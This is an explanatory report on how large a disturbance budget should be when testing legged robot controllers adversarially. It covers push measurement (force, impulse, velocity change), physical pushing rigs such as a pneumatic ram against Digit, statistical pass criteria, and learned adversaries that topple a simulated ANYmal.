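# How strong a disturbance should be in adversarial tests of legged robots

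## What a disturbance budget is and why its size decides the result

Legged robots walk on jointed legs. The two common kinds are humanoids, which have two legs and usually two arms, and four-legged robots. Legs let a robot climb stairs and step over rubble, but a legged robot can also fall over. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Lyu and Wang, 2025) points out that humanoids fall more readily than four-legged or wheeled robots. Their falls are also expensive, because a humanoid's body is tall, heavy and mostly rigid metal, so it absorbs little of the impact, and one broken knee or wrist takes the robot out of service.

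The controller is the software that turns a robot's sensor readings into joint commands and keeps it upright. In much current research it is a neural network trained by trial and error in simulation to walk. Shi and his co-authors work with the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 powered joints. Their network outputs new target joint positions 50 times a second, and a simpler control loop converts those targets into motor torques 200 times a second. A disturbance is anything that upsets the robot and is not set by the controller, such as a shove, a slippery floor or a dead motor.

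A test of balance needs a definition of failure. The obvious one is a fall, but papers define a fall differently. *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) counts a fall as soon as any part of the robot other than its feet touches the ground. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts one when the torso makes contact, the robot's base sinks below 0.30 m, or the body tilts past about 53 degrees. A humanoid that stumbles, puts a hand on the floor and walks on has fallen by the first definition but possibly not by the second.

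The simplest test applies random pushes to the robot. An adversary is a search procedure or trained program that chooses disturbances to make the robot fall. Without limits it will always succeed, since a large enough force can knock over any robot. The disturbance budget is the limit on the disturbances it may use.

### The budget as a set

Weng and colleagues model a test as a series of state updates. At each step the robot is in some state $s_t$ (its speed, for instance), the tester applies a disturbance $u_t$, and the robot's body and controller together produce the next state, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t)$, plus some noise. Some states count as falls. In these terms, a disturbance budget is the set $B$ of all sequences $(u_1, \dots, u_k)$ that the adversary may apply, and a controller passes if no sequence in $B$ leads to a fall.

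Enlarging a budget $B$ can turn passes into failures but never the reverse. No experiment is needed to show this, because any controller that passes a larger budget containing everything in $B$ also passes $B$.

A larger set of disturbances is different from a larger force, because a controller can withstand a strong push and still fall under a weaker one. Weng and colleagues tested controllers for Cassie, a two-legged robot, in simulation, with sideways forces of up to 20 N and forces of up to 40 N along the direction of walking. In one condition, with the robot slowing down, a controller withstood a sideways force of 20 N but fell under 10 N. A test that applied only 20 N would miss that failure, so a budget has to include milder disturbances as well as the extremes.

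Force is also only one of the things that a budget has to fix:

- Size: how hard the push is, in newtons, or how much it changes the robot's speed.
- Duration. The Cassie pushes lasted a second each. Spoljaric, Yan and Lee (2025), in *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning*, pushed a simulated four-legged robot for a tenth of a second. Ten times the duration at equal force means ten times the impulse, the momentum that the push transfers.
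- Direction. All six controllers that Spoljaric and colleagues compared coped better with pushes along the line of walking than with pushes from the side.
- Point of contact. Shi and colleagues push their humanoid on the head, the torso or the pelvis.
- Timing. Spoljaric and colleagues pick a random moment within a one-second window, so that no particular posture biases the result. An adversary would hunt through that window for the worst posture.
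- Number: how many pushes the robot receives in one run, and how close together.
- Rate of change: how quickly a force may grow or reverse. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, limit this as well as size, and give 10,000 N on a 50 kg robot as an example of an attack too large to teach anybody anything.
- Combination: which kinds of disturbance may act together. *SafeMind* (2026) reports separate tests of a four-legged robot under a 50 N push, a collapse of floor friction, 300 milliseconds without perception, and a 10 cm drop. The same push on the slippery floor would be a different test, and very likely a harder one.

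A better adversary finds existing falls sooner, but only a larger budget can add new ones. Weng and colleagues prove that, averaged over every conceivable robot, no order of working through a fixed set of disturbances finds falls faster than any other. Real robots are not drawn from every conceivable robot, and the theorem no longer applies once a tester knows something about the machine. Even so, tests of two controllers on Cassie showed a similar effect. One controller was weak against pushes from the rear left and the other against a different range of directions, so a search order that exposed one quickly was slow on the other.

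Changing the set of allowed forces had a clearer effect. Weng and colleagues let the simulated Cassie use either controller at random and compared two sets, each concentrated in a different region. Over 1,000 random runs, the same robot fell in 17% of cases with one set and 10% with the other.

A pass is also a statistical statement, because no search tries everything. Suppose a tester draws runs at random from the budget and a share $\varepsilon$ of them would end in a fall. The chance of seeing $N$ clean runs in a row is then $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. To push that chance down to $\beta$, the tester needs

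$$N \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

For $\varepsilon$ of one in a thousand and $\beta$ of one in ten thousand, that comes to 9,206 runs without a fall.

### Two controllers, three budgets

An invented example shows what goes wrong when the budget is too small or too large. Two controllers are tested on the same humanoid robot. The planted controller keeps the robot's feet in place and balances by shifting its weight. The stepping controller does the same, but also takes a quick step when shifting is not enough. The adversary may push the torso once, for a tenth of a second, from any horizontal direction and at any moment. The robot can fall from pushes of about 120 N or more with the planted controller, and about 300 N or more with the stepping controller.

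| Largest push allowed | Planted controller | Stepping controller |
|---|---|---|
| 50 N | passes | passes |
| 200 N | fails | passes |
| 600 N | fails | fails |

Only the 200 N budget shows the difference between the two controllers. They look equally good at 50 N, so an engineer who stops there ships the planted controller without learning that a moderate shove topples it. At 600 N both look bad, and the engineer may discard a recovery step that works.

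Published results follow the same pattern. Lee and colleagues gave a simulated G1 a sudden change of speed of 3.0 m/s in each of four directions, under four controllers. The survival rates were clearly separated, at 5.5%, 14.1%, 73.4% and 91.4%. They also varied the push in steps of 0.5 m/s and recorded the largest one at which each controller survived more than 80% of the time. That was 1.5 m/s for the weakest controller and 3.5 m/s for the strongest. (One of the thresholds in between is inconsistent with the survival rates, but these two are consistent with them.) With 80% as the pass mark, all four controllers would have passed a test at 1.5 m/s and failed one at 4.0 m/s.

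The test in *SafeMind* was too weak to find the limit of the paper's own controller, which had no failures in 200 runs of each of the four disturbances. The test does separate the controllers, since rival methods failed in 3 to 8% of runs. By the formula above, if the runs were random draws, 200 runs without a failure rule out a failure rate above roughly 1.5% with 95% confidence, but only for those four disturbances at those sizes. The results don't show how the controller would handle a force of 80 N.

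In the invented example, the stepping controller is never worse than the planted one, but the ranking of real controllers can change with the size of the push. Spoljaric and colleagues compared six controllers that differ in how they set the stiffness of the robot's joints. With pushes of up to 100 N, all six survived at least 99.4% of the time. With pushes of up to 150 N, the controller that sets one stiffness for each type of joint came first, at 100%, and the one that sets every joint separately came last, at 98.7%, though that gap is too small to rely on. With pushes of up to 300 N, the controller with separate settings came first, at 90.4%, and the winner at 150 N came last, at 81.6%.

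The size of the budget therefore determines which controllers pass and sometimes which one does best. The 200 N budget distinguishes the two controllers, but that alone doesn't make it realistic. If nobody in the building ever pushes harder than 50 N, the planted controller is adequate and the 200 N test rejects it needlessly. If 600 N shoves are routine there, neither controller is adequate.

### Four questions about a disturbance

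Arguments about whether a test is "realistic" tend to run together four questions that need different evidence.

One good record is enough to show that a disturbance can happen. In September 2026, Ameesha S (2026) reported in *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store* on a video of a man pushing a humanoid in a shop, after which the robot appeared to kick him. Some viewers suspected that a person was steering the robot by remote control, but that doubt concerns only the kick. The push matters for a disturbance budget because it shows that a shop visitor may shove a robot.

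A single video can't show how often a robot gets shoved. Estimating the rate requires counting both the shoves and the hours or visitors over which they occurred, and a rate measured in a shop may not hold in a warehouse.

Whether any controller could survive a given disturbance depends on the robot's body and surroundings: how strong the motors are, how far a leg can reach in the time available, and how well the feet grip. A fall that no software could have prevented is not evidence of bad software, but it may still be a good reason to keep the robot away from places where that disturbance is likely.

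The evidence on whether a manufacturer is responsible for a disturbance comes from law and safety standards, which cover the ordinary human behaviour a manufacturer has to expect, including behaviour that the instructions forbid.

Answering one question does not answer the next. A forklift can certainly drive into a humanoid, and no controller will keep the robot standing, so the collision is useless for comparing controllers, but it matters a good deal to whoever plans the warehouse. A hard kick may be rare but survivable. A fall then exposes a real weakness in the controller, and how often kicks happen affects how urgently that weakness needs fixing. This report first explains how to measure a push, then discusses the four questions in this order.

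### Training pushes are a different thing

Research papers report many push sizes, most of them from training. Developers push the simulated robot at intervals while it learns to walk, so that the controller also learns to recover. These push sizes look like a ready-made disturbance budget.

The pushes used to train legged robots are not necessarily estimates of what the robots will meet in use. In an influential set-up, described in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) pushed a simulated four-legged robot every 10 seconds, changing its speed by up to 1 m/s forward or back and up to 1 m/s sideways. Their stated purpose was to teach "a more stable stance". They based the simulated sensor noise on measurements from the real robot and chose terrains to represent real environments, but they cite no measurement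 for the pushes. A push every 10 seconds is 360 an hour, which is not a realistic rate for a robot at work.

Later projects use other values. *CAP* (2026) lists pushes of up to 0.75 m/s along each horizontal axis every 16 seconds for the Unitree G1. *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) lists pushes every 1 to 3 seconds that change sideways speed by up to 0.5 m/s. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses pushes of up to 0.5 m/s for the conventionally trained controller in its comparison, on a humanoid 1.80 m tall that weighs about 100 kg. These values can all be suitable as training settings, though they would contradict one another as estimates of how often people bump into robots.

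Researchers choose the range of disturbances used in training according to whether the robot learns. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), the range of random variation starts near zero and grows by one hundredth of its final width each time the simulated robot finishes a run without falling and keeps close enough to the commanded speed. Otherwise it shrinks by the same amount. According to *Kinematics-Aware Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Force-Capable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2025), a controller trained without a deliberate mix of strong and weak forces settles on the high-force cases and walks worse under low ones. Cha and colleagues disturb only half of the simulated robots in their own method, because otherwise a proper gait does not emerge. These are sound reasons for choosing a training range, but none of them concerns the disturbances a robot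 would meet in places such as a corridor or a shop, or from a person.

Researchers often still set test disturbances relative to the training range. For their harder test, Cha and colleagues widened the ranges of random variation by 10% and varied the floor friction further. Success fell from 94.1% to 89.5% for the conventionally trained controller and from 99.7% to 98.4% for their own. *ADAPT* (2026) likewise sorts its test forces by whether they lie inside or outside the training range. Spoljaric and colleagues trained with pushes of 50 to 150 N and tested up to 300 N. Such tests usefully measure how well a controller handles disturbances beyond those it trained on, but they don't show whether a careless person in a corridor pushes a little harder than the training range or five times as hard.

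## Measuring a push: force, impulse and change of speed

Some of the push sizes quoted so far are in newtons and others are in metres per second. Converting between them requires the duration of the force and the robot's mass.

### From newtons to metres per second

During a push the force rises from zero to a peak and falls away again. Peak force is the highest value it reaches, and duration is the time from first contact to last. Impulse is the force added up over that time,

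$$J = \int F\,dt,$$

in newton-seconds (N·s). For a constant force it is simply force times duration. It equals the momentum that the push transfers, so one newton-second is the same thing as one kilogram-metre per second. Dividing by the robot's mass $m$ gives the velocity change, $\Delta v = J/m$, which is the speed a free body of that mass would gain. If the body was at rest before, its kinetic energy afterwards is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}m\,\Delta v^2 = J^2/2m$, in joules.

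Take a push of 300 N that lasts 0.1 s. Its impulse is 30 N·s. The Unitree G1 weighs 35 kg according to Liu (2026), in *RecoverFormer*, so the push is worth 0.86 m/s and 12.9 J on that robot. On a 50 kg humanoid the same push is worth 0.6 m/s and 9 J. Changing the duration makes far more difference than changing the robot:

| 300 N for | Impulse | Velocity change, 35 kg | Velocity change, 50 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
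| 0.02 s | 6 N·s | 0.17 m/s | 0.12 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 30 N·s | 0.86 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 150 N·s | 4.3 m/s | 3.0 m/s |

All three durations occur in published work, so a figure such as 300 N is almost meaningless without a duration. In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) trained a controller for the humanoid Digit with simulated pushes of 200 to 800 N. Each lasted 20 milliseconds, so the strongest delivered 16 N·s. The real robot later withstood 200 N from the front or back for half a second, nominally 100 N·s. This physical push had a quarter of the force of the strongest training push but about six times the impulse. Early informal tests had suggested that a wider variety of training pushes brought no benefit, but the physical tests led the team to a different conclusion.

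Liu's simulated G1 experiments contain a similar mismatch. The training pushes were 50 to 200 N for one control step (0.02 s), an impulse of 1 to 4 N·s. The test pushes were 50 to 300 N for 0.1 s, an impulse of 5 to 30 N·s. Four of the six test forces lie within the training range, but all six impulses are above it.

Velocity change also lets us compare results from different papers. The 3.0 m/s change of speed in the tests by Lee and colleagues requires an impulse of 105 N·s on a 35 kg robot. Over a tenth of a second, that is a force of 1,050 N, three and a half times Liu's hardest push.

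Some researchers scale a push by the robot's weight instead. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) gives impulse as a percentage of body weight multiplied by seconds, from more than 300 pushes on the small two-legged robot Bolt. This is equivalent to giving the change in velocity, because a push of 4% of body weight for one second changes the velocity of a robot of any mass by $0.04 \times 9.81 = 0.39$ m/s. The paper likens such a push to a 2.8 kg ball striking a 70 kg person over one second. The comparison is incomplete without the ball's speed, which must be 9.8 m/s (about 35 km/h) for the ball to carry that much momentum.

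### Does balance respond to impulse or to force?

The best direct evidence comes from tests on people. In *Center of pressure displacement due to graded controlled perturbations to the trunk*, Paterna, Dvir and colleagues pushed 14 young adults between the shoulder blades with a compressed-air device that controlled force and duration separately. In one series they held the force at 40 N and varied the impulse from 2 to 10 N·s, and in the other they held the impulse at 5 N·s and varied the force from 20 to 100 N. The volunteers stood on a plate that tracked their centre of pressure, the point under the feet where the ground's support effectively acts. The distance this point moved correlated closely with impulse, at 0.96 on average. Its correlation with force averaged 0.49 and was not statistically significant in half of the volunteers.

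Paterna and colleagues chose pushes gentle enough that nobody would need to take a step. An impulse of 10 N·s changes the speed of a 62 kg person, the participants' average mass, by only 0.16 m/s. The result also had an exception, because at equal impulse the 100 N pushes moved the centre of pressure further than the 20 N and 40 N pushes did. The experiment is therefore good evidence for impulse as the main measure of a short push, but it can't show what happens to a robot near its limit.

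### Where force and height still matter

Dividing impulse by mass treats the robot as a free body, but a standing robot can push back through its feet. Suppose a 50 kg robot receives a steady push 1 m above the floor, and the edge of its feet lies 0.1 m beyond its centre of mass in the direction of the push. The robot weighs about 490 N, so even without leaning or stepping, it tips only if the force exceeds $490 \times 0.1 / 1 = 49$ N. A 40 N push could last ten seconds and deliver 400 N·s without toppling the robot, although dividing that impulse by its mass gives a speed of 8 m/s.

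Force is a better guide than impulse for long pushes. Whether a push counts as long depends on how fast the robot topples. The natural time scale for toppling is $\sqrt{h/g}$, where $h$ is the height of the centre of mass and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, which is about 0.3 s for a height of 1 m. Impulse describes a 0.1 s push well because the push ends before the robot has moved far. The push in the Digit demonstration lasted half a second, which gave the controller time to respond while the force was still acting, so its 100 N·s is not equivalent to a short blow of 100 N·s.

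Height matters because a high push tips the body more than a low one. Paterna and colleagues model a standing person as a rigid rod that pivots at the ankle. A short push $J$ at height $h_F$ above the ankle gives the rod a turning speed of

$$\omega = \frac{J\,h_F}{I + m d^2},$$

where $d$ is the distance from the ankle to the centre of mass and $I$ is the body's resistance to rotation about its centre of mass. With their values for an average volunteer, a 30 N·s push 1.2 m above the ankle sets the centre of mass moving at 0.46 m/s, close to the 0.48 m/s that $J/m$ predicts. The same push at 0.6 m gives only 0.23 m/s, because the ground absorbs the rest through the feet.

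Although real bodies bend, a push higher on the trunk still has a larger effect. In an earlier experiment by Dvir, Paterna and colleagues (*Linearity and repeatability of postural responses in relation to peak force*), each newton-second moved the centre of pressure by 1.68 cm when the push landed between the shoulder blades and by 1.20 cm when it landed on the lower back. For robots, *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) maps the largest recoverable force at several points on a simulated walking exoskeleton and its wearer, and this limit changes with both the point and the direction of the push. *Posture Control—Human-Inspired Approaches for Humanoid Robot Benchmarking* proposes scoring robots by how far they sway, adjusted for weight and height of the centre of mass, but reference ranges for such scores did not yet exist when it was written.

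Peak force matters most for damage. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) tests humanoid padding by dropping a 5 kg weight 1 m onto a sample while a sensor underneath records peak force and impulse. The weight lands with a momentum of about 22 kg·m/s. Stopping it in 5 milliseconds takes an average force of 4,400 N, and stopping it in 20 milliseconds takes 1,100 N. The two impacts would upset a robot's balance about equally, but the one with the higher force is more likely to crack a shell or a sensor.

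The striking object's kinetic energy also matters. A 3 kg object moving at 10 m/s and a 60 kg person drifting into the robot at 0.5 m/s both have 30 kg·m/s of momentum, but the object has 150 J of kinetic energy and the person has 7.5 J. A budget that caps only impulse would not distinguish between them.

### A compressed-air ram against Digit

Most physical push tests control none of these quantities well. Researchers have shoved robots by hand, kicked them, dragged them with ropes, poked them with hockey sticks and thrown yoga balls at them. In *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) instead used a linear impactor, a machine from injury research that drives a ram in a straight line into its target. Their impactor runs on compressed air and had already been used in tests of crash dummies and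 hockey helmets.

The ram weighs 6.4 kg and has a rectangular face of about 15 by 10 cm, centred 99.2 cm above the floor. Its top speed rises in proportion to the air pressure, which the operator sets. Between 1.5 and 4.4 m/s, the actual speed stayed within 0.1 m/s of the expected speed. The machine can reach about 10 m/s, which Weng and colleagues judged to be more than Digit could withstand.

Digit walked in place facing the ram, under one of three controllers:

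- TM plans steps from a simplified model of walking and computes the joint commands from the robot's full dynamics.
- TL uses a trained neural network for the high-level plan, with a conventional controller underneath.
- AR is an earlier version of the controller that the manufacturer, Agility Robotics, supplies with the robot. It stands still when the commanded speed is zero, so an operator kept it stepping with small speed commands.

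Foam covered the ram and the point of impact to protect a nearby camera. A loose tether to a sliding overhead rail kept the robot from hitting the floor, which protected the hardware but made scoring harder because the robot never completed a fall. Weng and colleagues decided each outcome from the operator's observation and the recorded motion, which leaves some room for judgement in close cases.

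Tests of each controller started at a pressure of about 50 pounds per square inch, rose to at most 95, and stopped if the robot fell twice in a row. TL received 9 impacts, TM 13 and AR 14, for a total of 36. The stopping rule is sensible with an expensive robot, but it makes the comparison depend partly on luck. A controller that falls 30% of the time at some setting has a 9% chance of falling in both of its next two trials, which would end its testing before any higher pressure was tried.

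Weng and colleagues argue that a fair test should fix the ram's momentum rather than the force. The force in a collision depends on how long the contact lasts, which depends partly on the robot. The ram slowed down faster against AR than against TM, especially at high speeds, probably because the two controllers move and react differently. If a tester required the same force every time, the blow needed would depend on the controller under test. Simulated tests avoid this problem only by applying a fixed force for a fixed time, which no physical tester could do. They also often keep the force pointing in the same direction while the robot turns.

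TM withstood a hit from a ram moving at 4.12 m/s, with a momentum of 26.376 kg·m/s. Weng and colleagues compare this with 26.506 kg·m/s, a published average for straight punches by Olympic boxers, but acknowledge that details such as the striking surface differ. They rank TM as statistically the best of the three controllers, although AR once recovered from a harder hit, at 4.23 m/s and 27.1 kg·m/s. The hardest hit a robot has survived is therefore a poor measure of its controller, because a single lucky trial can determine it.

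### Momentum sent and impulse received

The ram's momentum is something the tester can set, but it is not exactly what the robot receives. The impulse delivered is

$$J = m_{\text{ram}}\,(v_{\text{before}} - v_{\text{after}}).$$

The impulse the ram delivers equals its momentum before impact only if the ram is at rest when contact ends. A ram that hits at 4.12 m/s delivers 29.6 N·s if it bounces back at 0.5 m/s, and 23.2 N·s if it is still moving forward at 0.5 m/s when contact ends. Weng and colleagues recorded some hits in which the ram came to rest and others in which it rebounded, so impacts with equal momentum did not all deliver equal impulse.

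This is a limited problem for the proposal, because a rebound changes the impulse by tens of per cent, whereas contact time can change the force several times over, as with the padding. A tester who records the ram's speed throughout the impact can also calculate the delivered impulse afterwards. It is therefore sensible to set the momentum and report the impulse as well.

*AthenaZero* (2026) describes a pendulum that measures impulse directly. It carries a 1 kg mass and a force sensor that takes 1,000 readings a second, and integrating the readings over time gives the impulse, $\int F\,dt$. The pendulum struck robot arms to find their effective mass, meaning the mass an arm appears to have when struck. The same idea applies to a humanoid, because a loose forearm resists a blow much less than the torso does. Dividing the impulse by the whole robot's mass would hide this difference.

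### No sharp line between standing and falling

The Digit tests cast doubt on the idea of a sharp limit between hits the robot can recover from and hits that make it fall. Under TL the robot recovered from a hit at 3.214 m/s and fell at 3.216 m/s. The two hits differed in momentum by about 0.013 kg·m/s, far less than the operator can control, so they were in practice the same test with different outcomes. Under AR the robot fell at 3.89 m/s but recovered from a faster hit at 4.23 m/s.

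Weng and colleagues present the AR pair as evidence that a harder impact doesn't always do more harm, but two trials are too few to establish this. If the chance of falling were 50% at 3.89 m/s and 60% at 4.23 m/s, the robot would still fall at the lower speed and recover at the higher one in one of every five such pairs of trials. The claim may be true, and the Cassie simulations contained a clear case of it.

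Part of the variation comes from the phase of the step. In the simulations in *Online iLQR-MPC with Whole-Body Control for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), the robot resists a sideways push more easily when it is towards the standing leg, because that foot can press back against it. When the push is away from the standing leg, the robot can recover only by stepping sideways quickly, and it has little room to place the foot. Weng and colleagues did not control the phase, because they consider it unfair to require that a robot be tested at one particular phase.

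Tests with larger samples show the recovery rate falling gradually as force increases, rather than dropping abruptly at a single limit. Liu ran 200 simulated pushes at each force, and the G1 recovered in 100% of them at 50 and 100 N, 85% at 150 N, 79% at 200 N and 68% at both 250 and 300 N. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) also reports a gradual decline for the Unitree H1-2, tested from five starting poses and with forces up to 500 N.

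A tester therefore has to repeat pushes at a range of sizes and report how often the robot falls at each size. With 200 trials, a recovery rate of 68% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. With 10 trials, the margin is nearly 30 points, which is too wide to rank most controllers. Results can differ even between large samples. In a separate test, Liu again applied 200 pushes of 150 N to the unmodified robot, and it recovered from 93.5% of them instead of 85%. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that big, so some condition probably differed between the two tests.

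Test results are harder to repeat with humanoids than with older kinds of robot. In *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025) ran a standard positioning test three times each on an industrial arm and a G1 humanoid. The arm's average error was 0.017 mm every time, while the G1's differed substantially from one run to the next. They propose a way of estimating averages, such as a fall rate over a stated range of pushes, that gives different testers matching answers but loses some accuracy.

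Anyone who still wants a single number has to say which point on the slope it marks. Lee and colleagues used the largest push with more than 80% survival. Balance researchers make the same choice when they test people. *Slower reactive stepping kinematics are associated with lower clinical balance function* sets its threshold at the disturbance that makes a person step in about half of trials. *Predicting reactive stepping in response to perturbations by using a classification approach* instead defines the threshold as the strongest force at which the person does not step, and tries each force three times. This rule can set the threshold too high, because a person who steps half the time at a given force has a one-in-eight chance of not stepping in any of three trials.

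Spoljaric and colleagues used the force and angle of their simulated pushes to fit a boundary between falls and recoveries. Such a boundary makes directions easy to compare, but it needs to be reported with a fall rate, because some falls may lie inside it and some recoveries outside.

An adversary that controls the timing of a push can raise the fall rate without changing the push's size. Suppose a robot survives a certain push nine times in ten when the timing is random, and falls only when the push lands just as a foot leaves the ground. The adversary will pick that moment every time, raising the fall rate from 10% to nearly 100%. The random-timing rate is closer to what a robot would experience among people who pay no attention to its steps, while the worst-timing rate helps the engineer find the weakness. Anyone setting a disturbance budget has to state which rate the pass mark refers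 to.

### What each way of pushing holds constant

The ram is one of several ways to deliver a push, and each of them fixes some quantities and lets others vary.

A falling or swinging mass, like the ram, arrives with a set momentum. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Booster Lab*, dropped a 10 kg ball from a height of 1.3 m to strike the Booster T1 humanoid, and estimate that the robot received up to about 50 N·s. That is almost exactly the momentum of a 10 kg ball after a 1.3 m drop, so they seem to have assumed that the ball fell the full 1.3 m and stopped on impact. If the 1.3 m was measured from the floor and the ball hit the torso at 0.8 m, it had fallen only half a metre and carried about 31 kg·m/s.

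*FRASA* (Gaspard, Duclusaud and colleagues, 2024) reports the energy of its 0.9 kg pendulum at impact, which was 4 to 7.3 J. Since momentum is $\sqrt{2mE}$, that is 2.7 to 3.6 kg·m/s. These values are small compared with Digit's, but the robot weighs only 7.5 kg, so a pendulum that stopped completely on impact would change the robot's speed by 0.36 to 0.48 m/s.

Van Marum and colleagues built their pusher from a hanging weight, a rope and a timer that disconnects the weight. The device is inexpensive, and it fixes the duration of the pull and the height at which the rope attaches, 122 cm on Digit. The force is not fully constant, because a hanging weight pulls with its full force only while it isn't accelerating, and it accelerates whenever the robot gives way. If a 20 kg weight pulled on a 50 kg body that was free to move, the rope would carry about 140 N instead of 196 N. The force on a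 robot that braces itself would be between these values, so this device has a milder form of the problem that Weng and colleagues found with force.

Pushes delivered by hand vary in force, duration and impulse. The operator in the experiment by Dvir and colleagues had trained to push with peak forces between 20 and 60 N, and 93% of the pushes fell within that range. But the impulses ranged from 0.62 to 5.54 N·s, a ninefold spread, because the pushes lasted from 45 to 353 milliseconds. A force sensor in the handle did record the push each person received.

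Without a sensor, researchers have to infer the push from its effect. *Reactive Humanoid Multi-Contact Using Learned Stability Models* (2026) uses the robot's capture point, the spot on the ground where it must step to come to rest. It estimates the size of a push from how fast the error in that point grew at the moment of the push, and the average differed by less than 5% between the two planners it compared. This is a reasonable check that the pushes were similar, but the estimate depends on the robot's response as well as on the push, so a controller that reacts very quickly could make the pushes it receives look weaker.

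In simulation, a tester can also change the robot's velocity directly, as Chen and colleagues do in training. This sets the velocity change exactly, regardless of the robot's mass. But this method has no point of contact and no duration, so it can't represent the difference between a shove at the shoulder and one at the hip.

| Method | What the tester fixes | What still varies |
|---|---|---|
| Ram (Weng and colleagues) | Momentum on arrival, height | Contact time, force, rebound |
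| Falling ball (Chen and colleagues) | Mass and drop, so momentum on arrival | Contact time, force, rebound, exact point of contact |
| Pendulum with force sensor (*AthenaZero*) | Momentum on arrival | Contact time and force, but the sensor records both |
| Weight on a rope (van Marum and colleagues) | Weight, duration, height | Force, when the robot gives way |
| Force-controlled pusher (Paterna and colleagues) | Force and duration, for light pushes | Small errors in the shortest pushes |
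| Hand push (Dvir and colleagues) | Roughly the peak force | Duration and impulse |
| Simulated force (Liu) | Force, duration, impulse | The robot's posture and step phase |
| Simulated velocity change (Chen and colleagues) | Velocity change | The impulse needed, which grows with mass |

The choice of measure matters when a laboratory tries to confirm on hardware a fall that an adversary found in simulation. If the push is reported only as a 0.8 m/s velocity change, the laboratory would know the impulse to aim for, 40 N·s on a 50 kg robot, but not where to push or for how long. One laboratory might use a ram at 99 cm and another a rope at 122 cm. The higher push would have 23% more leverage about the ground, so the two might well get different results from the same robot. A push budget can avoid this by giving the impulse or velocity change together with a range of durations and contact heights,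 and a cap on peak force where damage is a concern.

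## Why a limit on each push does not limit a sequence of pushes

A disturbance budget can set the size, duration and height of each push without restricting the sequence of pushes. An adversary allowed to choose a new force at every control step, 50 times a second, can disturb the robot far more than a single force within the same limit could.

The clearest published case comes from ETH Zurich, where Shi and colleagues trained adversaries against ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They argue that an attack should be something the robot might realistically meet at work. That excludes the 10,000 N push mentioned earlier (about twenty times the weight of a 50 kg robot) and velocity commands that change at 100 m/s². They justify the limits they did use by citing practical experience with robots in the field.

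This rule excludes absurd tests, but it leaves a wide range between 100 N and 10,000 N. The team uses a recording to support one of its limits, the one on error in the robot's estimate of its own orientation. It offers no such measurement for the forces, so those limits rest on judgement.

### A hundred newtons at the right moments

The simplest experiment used a small neural-network controller based on Rudin and colleagues' set-up. The controller could not sense the terrain, and the ETH team trained it without random disturbances. In simulation, they told it to walk forward at 0.4 m/s on flat ground.

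The adversary was a second network. At each step it received the same information as the controller, including the position and speed of every joint, and chose a horizontal force of up to 100 N along each axis to apply to the robot's body. During training it lost a point for every step the robot stayed up. It also earned smaller rewards for tilting the body, shaking it and driving the motors past their torque limits, so that it had something to learn from before it caused its first fall.

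At first the adversary could push sideways from one side only. It made the robot fall every time. Shi and colleagues compared this with four conventional tests within the same limits:

- a constant push of random strength and direction
- random pushes, one every two seconds
- full-strength pushes in random directions, one every two seconds
- a random push lasting 0.2 s

None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials. If the trials were random draws, this result rules out a failure rate above 0.3% with 95% confidence. A tester who relied on random pushes would have had good statistical grounds for passing a controller that a learned adversary could reliably topple.

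Shi and colleagues then retrained the controller on the successful attack and trained a new adversary that could apply sideways force in either direction. The robot fell again, mostly because of pushes in the direction that the earlier adversary could not use. A controller trained with random forces of up to 100 N, which changed five times a second, withstood larger forces than one without such training, but an adversary limited to 100 N still brought it down.

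Another group, Long, Yu and colleagues (2024), found similar results when they compared controllers for four-legged robots under several kinds of force in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*. At least on rough slopes, a controller trained on random forces handled continuous random forces of up to 100 N about as well as their own controller, which was trained against a learned adversary. But when they trained an adversary specifically against each controller, the one trained on random forces failed at the first attack, while theirs withstood many.

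The ETH team also tested whether people could find these weaknesses. They recruited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics and gave each five minutes with joysticks that applied forces of up to 100 N to the simulated robot. The volunteers could also override its sideways and turning commands. Three volunteers made the robot fall, after 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. For a fairer comparison, the team trained an adversary that had no joint data and could change its output only five times a second. It made the robot fall in 1.38 seconds on average, enough time for about seven choices, and the falls were more violent.

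That contest is useful evidence about skill but poor evidence about real shoves, because using a joystick takes no strength or footing and carries no risk of the robot falling on the user. Some of those sequences would be harder to apply by hand, though a person may be able to shove with more than 100 N.

### Small disturbances in combination

The team's other main experiment tested a much more robust controller, which senses the terrain and rarely fails in the field. This controller had run on ANYmal during a mission in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. The adversary could now alter the robot's commands, falsify its orientation estimate and apply forces to its feet to imitate stumbling and slipping. Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum in each 0.02 s control step.

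| What the adversary may change | Limit | Largest change per step |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded speed, forward and sideways | ±0.5 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| Commanded turning speed | ±0.5 rad/s | 0.05 rad/s |
| Error in roll, pitch and yaw | ±3° | 0.3° |
| Force on the feet | ±15 N | 1.5 N |

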